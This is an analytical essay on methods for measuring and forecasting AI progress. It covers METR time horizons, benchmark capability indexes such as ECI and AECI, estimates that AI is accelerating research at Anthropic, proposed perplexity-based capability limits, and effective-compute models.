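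The suite is weakest on its longest tasks. Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the other times are estimates. Across the whole suite, 29% of the human times are experts' estimates, because METR had no timings for those tasks or too few successful ones.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The formula helps explain why. If b is 0.6 and all 31 long tasks take eight hours, a system with a 16-hour horizon should complete 60% of them, and a system with a 32-hour horizon 70%. The difference is about three tasks, so luck on a handful of tasks, or a few bad time estimates, could double the measured horizon.

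METR used both human timing and estimates of difficulty for its second suite, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 and which has much longer tasks. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. The cost of timing people on such long tasks would by itself make some estimating hard to avoid. Four attempts at a 200-hour task take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks of skilled labour, and some of those attempts will fail.

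Random errors in the estimates partly cancel out across tasks, but shared errors don't. If experts consistently guess twice the true time for long tasks, horizons in that range come out twice as long. An overestimate that grows with task length is worse, because it makes AI progress appear faster than it is. If the estimated time rises as the true time to the power 1.2, for example, a real tenfold increase looks sixteenfold. To detect such errors, METR would need to time people on at least a few very long tasks and compare the results with estimates made beforehand.

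### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. This was true in the original suite. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, found that the systems of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. However, the relation can be strong over the whole range and still be weak in part of it. The logistic formula also makes the more specific assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

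Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026, using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t).

Here α is the system's ability, while β and f are the same for all systems. Nguyen and Fithian modeled f as a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time increases. METR had previously tried splines without improving on the straight line, but it had fitted a separate one to each system. Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all 26 systems, so they could estimate its shape from the combined data.

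Their fuller model sets each task's difficulty to f(log t) plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at the same task to agree. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than six independent results would.

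Difficulty for the AI systems rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it increased only slightly.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can therefore require different gains in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of task length adds 0.1 units of difficulty on the flat stretch and 1 unit above it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is 3.3 doublings, which requires 0.33 units of extra ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also 3.3 doublings, but it requires 3.3 units, ten times as much.

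Horizons on the flat stretch are also unstable, because a small change in measured ability shifts them a lot. That may be part of why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR revised its tasks, although METR did not test this explanation.

To check that the new curve was better and not merely more flexible, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Both models beat the shared-slope straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincided. A forecast that starts from a horizon of 12 hours is therefore almost unaffected, but forecasters should be careful about drawing strong conclusions from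 the speed of progress in the GPT-4 period.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α, stretched to fit METR's scale, and the result matched METR's horizons almost exactly, more closely than their own improved horizons did. They suggest that the straight-line method may have been estimating a general ability at software tasks all along. If so, the upward trend in METR's chart can be a fair picture of progress even where its labels in human minutes are misleading.

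Nguyen and Fithian's result is most relevant to tasks longer than those measured so far. The longest tasks in the suite they studied take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily after that. If difficulty were nearly flat again between 50 and 500 hours, a small improvement could move the best system's horizon from 50 hours to 500, which would look like explosive progress on the chart. If difficulty rose unusually steeply, a large improvement would barely move the horizon and would look like a stall. A straight-line fit could not reveal either pattern, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time beside every set of horizons. For the November suite, such a plot would be at least as useful as more precise horizon estimates.

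They state explicitly that their tests assume the tasks represent real work, one number for difficulty and one for ability are enough, and human time has the same meaning for every task. The gap between benchmark horizons and the much shorter ones inside OpenAI and Google mainly concerns the first assumption, and fitting a better curve to METR's data would not close that gap.

### Other kinds of work

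Outside software, the link between human time and difficulty is often weaker. Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied METR's method to other domains in 2025 and found similar exponential trends in many of them, but with very different horizons. For example, horizons were tens of times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen than on software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so anyone quoting a figure for "AI's time horizon" has to specify the domain.

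In video understanding, Kwa and Cheng found a low correlation between human time and AI success, and METR doubted that the metric was sound there. The correlation is probably low because a person needs an hour to watch an hour of video, however simple the question about it is. In April 2026, Matthias Mertens and colleagues found that human time also predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of tasks from the labour market, which is a more serious limitation for anyone modelling employment.

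A weak relation gives a small value of b, and the formula then produces absurd results. With b = 0.1 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^10 hours, or about a twenty-fifth of a second. This means that task length explains almost nothing about success in that domain, so the 50% horizon is uninformative as well. It doesn't mean that the system is hopelessly unreliable. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, some tasks may still be consistently harder than others for AI, but human time doesn't identify which ones.

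### Inferring human time from AI results

Since timing people is expensive, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to work backwards from AI results. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In their version, a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty d with probability

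P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. A task that only the strongest systems can do gets a high difficulty, whatever its subject. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Liu and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks to relate this scale to human time. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, and the linear fit accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This relationship can be used to predict human time for tasks from other benchmarks without timing a person on them. For example, if such a task is three units harder than a typical 30-minute METR task, its predicted human time is 30 × 2.26³ = 346 minutes, or nearly six hours.

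They applied the conversion to four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (hacking challenges). Some human times were available for SWE-bench and Cybench, and they report that the predictions agreed well with these. They also recovered exponential growth at close to METR's rate from AI results alone.

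The method is circular, though. Strictly, a predicted time of six hours means that AI systems find the task about as hard as a six-hour METR task. This equals the time a person would need only if human time and AI difficulty are related in the same way in the new domain. Suppose that AI is unusually bad at some kind of office work that people finish in 20 minutes. BRIDGE would assign it a time of several hours, which would hide the weakness, while a METR-style measurement would show it as a short horizon. The results from video and the labour market suggest that this kind of error will be fairly common.

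The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also makes the conversion unreliable there, since tasks with very different human times have almost the same difficulty. A task that no system can do provides almost no information for the method, which is why Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of Cybench. BRIDGE therefore can't replace human timing for tasks far beyond current systems, which is where METR most needs a substitute. It is probably most useful for filling gaps within software, where people have already timed a sample of similar tasks.

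### Rating tasks on several scales

Another approach is to rate a task on several scales rather than describe it with one number. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates each task on 18 scales of demand. The scales cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, several fields of knowledge, and other features such as how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. A language model uses written rubrics to assign each question a level on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand).

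Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of demand and tested 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand and defined its ability as the level at which it succeeded half the time. METR uses the same method with human working time in place of the level of demand. The resulting profile of 18 abilities can show that a model is strong at reasoning and weak in specialised knowledge, whereas a single time horizon would average the two.

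The ratings also describe benchmarks. For example, a benchmark that uses civil service examinations is meant to test logical reasoning, but it turned out to require specialised knowledge as well, so a system could improve its score without reasoning any better.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict from the 18 ratings whether a given system would answer a new question correctly. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two leading models of 2024, the predictions were right about 88% of the time. They were more accurate than predictions by models that worked directly from the text of the question, particularly on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. If a system answers 80% of questions correctly, a forecaster who always predicts success is right 80% of the time, so 88% is less impressive than it sounds. The advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks is better evidence that the ratings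 are useful, because it suggests that the scales capture something general about difficulty.

ADeLe has two drawbacks for modeling AI progress. Its levels have no everyday meaning, so an employer would learn little from hearing that a system's reasoning rose from 3.2 to 3.9. And Zhou and colleagues tested it mainly on questions that a system answers in one go, while forecasts that use time horizons are about agents working on long projects. We don't yet know whether the ratings would predict success on a 20-hour programming task.

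A modeller can also keep human time and add a small portfolio of other features. METR's original paper took a step in this direction by rating its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or mistakes are hard to undo. Adding a messiness score m to the logistic curve gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = b(log h − log t) − c × m,

and the 50% horizon for tasks with score m becomes h × e^(−cm/b). Suppose that each point of messiness cuts the odds of success by 30%. For a system with a 12-hour horizon on perfectly clean tasks and a slope of 0.6, three points of messiness shorten the horizon to about two hours. With a slope of 1, it would be about four hours. Penalties that seem modest in odds can therefore produce large gaps in horizons, especially when the curve is shallow.

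A portfolio like this would let METR report one horizon for clean, checkable tasks and another for messy ones, in units that people understand. An employer could then rate its own work on the same features and look up the closest match. METR's current data make this difficult. Its 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, so a model with ten features would have about eight families per feature, and in many families the features occur together. If nearly all the long tasks are also messy, no statistical method can reliably separate the effect of length from that of mess. This may be why the earlier attempt to explain AI's uneven abilities from properties of METR's tasks found little. Designers of the next suite could help by including short messy tasks and long clean ones.

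## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

A profile of 18 abilities, such as ADeLe produces, doesn't give a single trend line. Researchers who want one use a capability index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR has a third index, MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its method in their November 2026 update.

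An index is useful because any one benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the other end, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

### Joining tests that few systems share

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They had 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 entries, so about four-fifths of it was empty. To compare systems that had never taken the same test, they assumed that every score follows one formula:

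score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope a controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A system scores 50% when C equals D. This is the item response formula that Liu and colleagues used for single tasks, applied here to a benchmark's overall score.

Rearranging the formula gives a(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)), the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and system X scores 27% on it and system Y scores 88%. The log-odds are about −1 for X and 2 for Y. Subtracting one from the other cancels the difficulty, so the two systems are about 3 units of capability apart.

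Suppose that Y also takes a harder benchmark with the same slope and scores 12%, while a newer system, Z, scores 50% on it. Z is 2 units above Y and therefore 5 units above X, although X and Z have no test in common. If the first benchmark's difficulty is 0, the formula also predicts X's score on the harder benchmark and Z's score on the first.

| System | Capability | Benchmark 1 (difficulty 0) | Benchmark 2 (difficulty 4) |
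|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 27% | 0.7% (predicted) |
| Y | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Z | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 50% |

Neither benchmark alone could have measured the gap between X and Z well, because either X or Z would have scored near the floor or the ceiling on each one.

Real benchmarks have different slopes. If two systems' scores differ by 3 in log-odds on one benchmark and by 1.5 on another, the second has half the slope. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. A system with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

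Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and they added a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI now estimates them together with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each system. It publishes the average with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. Neither method uses release dates or training compute, so neither forces the capability estimates to rise steadily over time.

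Scores near 0% or 100% add little to the estimate of a system's capability. Suppose that scores on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope typically miss the formula's prediction by 10 percentage points when the prediction is 50%. An error of that size shifts the estimated capability by about 2 ECI points. In Epoch AI's model, the typical error is then only 2 percentage points when the prediction is 99%, but the curve is so flat there that this 2-point error shifts the estimate by nearly 10 ECI points. This is presumably why Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues think that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, which have few high scores so far.

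Like Liu and colleagues' scale, this one has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no error bars, and the interval for any other system describes its position relative to them. Percentage differences between scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the current units, but it was 35% or 46% above in the original units, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

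### One dimension or several

A single number makes sense only if systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and mostly they do. Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

The index also predicts METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the systems that had both, and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%.

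These figures somewhat overstate the case for a single dimension, because almost every score has risen since 2020 and any two quantities that rise over the same years will be correlated. A harder test would be whether the index predicts differences between systems released in the same month.

The prediction errors are evidence that capability has more than one dimension. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. These differences also mean that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking, since an index with more programming tests will favour Anthropic.

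Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading systems rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also estimated that a system's time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability. A year's gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so it doubles about every four months. The same progress looks linear on the capability index and exponential when measured by time horizon, because the formula converts one scale into the other. To decide which picture is right, one would need to know which scale has the correct spacing.

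### Where the spacing comes from

On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts of the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is an example, since 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as 20 to 30. A claim that progress has doubled in speed requires such a scale. The zero and unit can be arbitrary because they don't affect the ratio between two increases. If an index on an interval scale rises by 15 points one year and 30 the next, progress was twice as fast in the second year, whatever the units. But the comparison does depend on the scale being evenly spaced. Critics argue that no current metric of AI capability is an interval scale, and that the spacing of indexes like the ECI comes from the modellers' assumptions.

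One of these assumptions is the logistic curve. If the best system scores 50% on a benchmark in the first year, 88% in the second and 98.2% in the third, a logistic curve implies that capability rose by the same amount each year. Under other S-shaped curves common in statistics, the yearly gains would not be equal.

| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 88% | Gain from 88% to 98.2% | Change of pace |
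|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.00 | 2.00 | None |
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 1.18 | 0.92 | 22% slower |
| Complementary log-log (approaches 100% fast) | 1.12 | 0.64 | 43% slower |
| Log-log (approaches 100% slowly) | 1.70 | 1.95 | 15% faster |

The choice of curve matters less with dozens of overlapping benchmarks, because a system's position depends mostly on tests where it scores near the middle of the range, and the curves differ least there. Switching curves would probably change the gaps between neighbouring systems but not the broad trend.

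The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted and stretched. Suppose instead that each benchmark has its own rising curve, f, so that score = f(C). We could replace every capability C with another rising function of it, such as C³, and redraw each benchmark's curve to compensate. All the predicted scores would stay the same, so we could not tell the two scales apart with any amount of data. We could still rank the systems, but not measure the distances between them. Real benchmark curves are only roughly S-shaped, and some are less so than others.

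The choice of tests also depends on the systems being tested. To separate today's leading systems from one another, designers write questions that those systems sometimes get right. The fit relies on the shared curve to distinguish a real acceleration from a change in the kind of benchmark people build, so if the curve is wrong, the two can look alike.

Even a scale that measured benchmark success in perfectly equal intervals would not measure ability in equal intervals. A student who goes from half marks on a mathematics exam to three-quarters has tripled the odds of a right answer, but hasn't become three times as good at mathematics. Time horizons have a real zero and a familiar unit, but they have the same problem. If capability were proportional to hours, the increase from a 5-hour horizon to a 12-hour one in early 2026 would have been bigger than all previous progress in AI. Taking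 logarithms avoids that absurd result, but it doesn't make the steps equal, because Fithian found one tenfold increase much easier than the next.

### The bend of 2024

The ECI scores of leading systems began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived at about the same time. Epoch AI considers the acceleration real, but critics say part of it may be an artifact of the tests.

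Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 on cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were built for. Suppose systems gain 10 points a year in reasoning and 4 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 7 points a year. If newer benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 8.8 points a year, which is 26% faster even though the systems are improving at the same rate as before. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those from before 2024. One would expect this if the newer benchmarks better matched current systems' strengths, but it doesn't prove that they do.

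Epoch AI has three arguments for its position. The fit contains no dates, yet the trend before the bend was nearly straight, which would be a strange coincidence if the scale's spacing were badly distorted. The trends in two other metrics, a set of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizon, bent at about the same time. And Epoch AI claims only that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress in capability, not that everything people care about is proportional to the index.

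The agreement between metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share a fault. METR's suite combines very short computer operations with longer software tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, the trend will steepen as systems progress from the short tasks to the longer ones, even if they improve at a constant rate. WeirdML, the metric on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and doesn't combine different groups of tasks in this way.

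The strongest argument that the change is real is that the trend has a sharp corner. If a point on the index represents more capability in some places than in others, that difference normally varies gradually along the scale, so it can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create a sharp corner. Systems just before and just after the corner have nearly the same capability, so a point represents the same amount on both sides, and the ratio of the two speeds is right even if the scale is uneven elsewhere. The corner could be an artefact only if the scale changed abruptly at that level of capability, for example because of a sudden wave of new benchmarks. In that case, every company's progress should appear to speed up when its systems reach that level, whenever that happens.

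Companies' trends don't seem to have all bent at the same part of the scale. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), written after METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared, separates the ECI trend by company. It attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, whose trend became almost the same as the industry's for a while. Anthropic's models showed no break in 2024 but one of about the same size in late 2025. In Ho and colleagues' data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 2.22, had nearly caught up with OpenAI's o1, at 2.28, so Anthropic passed this part of the scale without an obvious bend. The data are sparse and noisy, but they count against the idea that a fault in the scale produced the whole 2024 acceleration.

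Splitting the trend by company also guards against an error unrelated to spacing. If one company starts behind but improves faster, the trend for the best system available will steepen when that company takes the lead, even if neither company has changed pace. Totals can accelerate for a similar reason. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Money is an interval scale, so the acceleration in total revenue is real. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if two companies start with revenues of 90 and 10 and grow threefold and tenfold a year, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in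 the second.

Gradual acceleration is harder to detect than a sudden change in slope. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* applied a Bayesian item response model to METR's task results and found that four trend shapes, including a straight line, an accelerating curve and one that levels off, fitted equally well but gave different forecasts.

Claims about order are therefore reliable, such as that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 or that Anthropic's newest systems are ahead of last year's. The claim that something changed for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025 is also fairly reliable. A ratio between the average speeds of two long periods is unreliable, because the periods cover different parts of the scale. A measured speed-up of 1.9 is really about 1.3 if a point at the top of the index represents 30% less real improvement than a point lower down, and about 2.5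 if it represents 30% more.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on its own development is a ratio of this kind. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models.

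EconoTimes reports that METR estimated AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval covers random error within one analysis, and it excludes the lowest of these estimates. Neither range accounts for the possibility that equal steps on the index don't represent equal gains in capability.

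METR's broader estimate, which also uses other evidence, is that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks is twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This wider range is better for forecasting because it allows for errors that the statistics on AECI leave out.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ECI trends by company suggest another explanation. OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, so including its models would make the baseline faster than Anthropic's own and the ratio smaller.

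People also disagree about the shape of the acceleration. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's previous AECI trend, while Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it, which looks like a single jump from a bigger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support that reading, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

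Progress may also have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fit the data quite well. On METR's steeper trend, AECI rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an old pace of about 15 points a year. A 5-point jump plus a year of growth at 1.63 times the old pace comes to about 30 points, so the two trends would be hard to tell apart from a single year of noisy scores. By the third year, the total gain would be 87 points on METR's trend and about 80 with the jump. Forecasts also depend on what caused the jump, because if it came from model size, Anthropic could keep getting such jumps only by paying for ever larger models.

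METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed, and some answers to informal Slack polls put AI's effect as high as 12-fold. METR gave these answers little weight because nobody had thought about them for long.

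The result of such an attribution also depends on whether AI's share is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. On a linear scale, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used.

The comment by nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year after OpenAI's. This explanation fits the public data well and is compatible with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR, which has seen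 much more, thinks AI is now the main cause.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because the evidence is mostly secret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw material it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR took no payment, and disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

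Future data should help separate the explanations. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its trend should stay straight at the new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and OpenAI's trend should bend again. METR also raised the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio of its new pace to its old one.

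### A safety threshold defined by speed

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that uses this ratio. The company meets the threshold if overall progress in capabilities is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

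METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought it had probably done so already.

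The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so we can't tell from AECI whether the pace has doubled. The policy's baseline also differs from METR's. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was faster than the average, the ratio under the policy's baseline is smaller. "Overall" progress also covers more than AECI measures. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work.

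These problems don't mean that Anthropic should wait for a better index, because a warning threshold is supposed to trigger early and the second condition requires only that AI's role be plausible. But the threshold is an exact factor of two on a scale with uncertain spacing, which gives the company a lot of freedom in deciding when it has been met. Anthropic could reduce that freedom by naming the index, benchmarks and baseline period in advance. It could also require a second measure that doesn't depend on the spacing, such as the time a fixed research project takes with and without AI.

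### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that these limits change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested using perplexity to measure where a system stands relative to the limits.

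Perplexity is attractive as a common capability scale because it varies smoothly and doesn't depend on designers writing ever harder questions. But companies would have to use the same text for every model and count loss per character, because perplexity per token depends on how a model divides the text. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 500. One divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 2 and 2.5, so their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2.

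Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's figures on the measure and offers to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Under a limit, a company would game the measure by making its model look worse, which isn't hard. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 90%. If the company flattens the model's probabilities so that this figure drops to 60%, the perplexity on that token rises from 1.1 to 1.7. The correct token is still the model's first choice, so its answers needn't change. An inspector could catch this particular trick by readjusting the probabilities before measuring, but would need access to the model.

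The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Perplexity leaves out much of what this training adds, so a company that has reached its limit could keep using reinforcement learning to add capability, and the limit would give it an incentive to do so.

Uneven spacing matters much less for a limit on capability than for Anthropic's threshold, because a limit only requires a measure that ranks systems correctly, so that a more dangerous system never appears safer than a less dangerous one. Kaplan's objections are serious because they imply that perplexity can get even the ranking wrong. A capability index would probably do better, since it includes what reinforcement learning adds, but a developer can also game an index by having its model fail some questions on purpose. Any such limit would therefore need outside testers who can train the model further to find out how well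 it can perform.

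## Modelling progress from compute, algorithms and research labour

Causal models start from the inputs that drive progress, such as chips, algorithms and researchers, which a capability index doesn't include. In the usual version, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms get more performance from each unit of computing power, and computing power and algorithms together determine how well the resulting systems perform.

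### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms:

effective compute = A × C.

C is the number of operations in a training run. A measures how efficient today's methods are relative to those of a reference year. If today's methods need half as much compute to reach the same performance, A is 2. If a company trains with three times as much compute as before and methods that are twice as efficient, its effective compute is six times as large. Most estimates of A include the gains from better training data, because these also reduce the compute needed.

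The best-known early forecast of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when a developer could afford that much. The median date was around 2050. According to an Epoch AI newsletter post, the writer Scott Alexander later thought this might be more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimate of that progress was low partly because of a reasonable worry that developers tune their systems to benchmarks, so that measured gains overstate real ones.

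That kind of error matters most when compute grows slowly. Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute. If physical compute doubles every year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 30 months, the milestone is about 14 years away. If efficiency doubles every 8 months instead, it is 8 years away.

### Growth in training compute and chips

Researchers usually estimate training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. To find the growth rate, researchers plot these estimates for leading models on a logarithmic axis against release date and fit a straight line. Epoch AI puts growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval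 of 4 to 6. That interval reflects scatter around the line. It doesn't cover errors that the individual estimates share, and many companies no longer publish the numbers needed to check the estimates.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. That total has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The dashboard gives no intervals for either figure. Multiplying the two would count hardware improvements twice, because the computing power sold already reflects better chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also uses a factor of 2.5, but for growth in spending. It multiplies this by 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which it rounds down to tenfold growth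 in effective compute a year.

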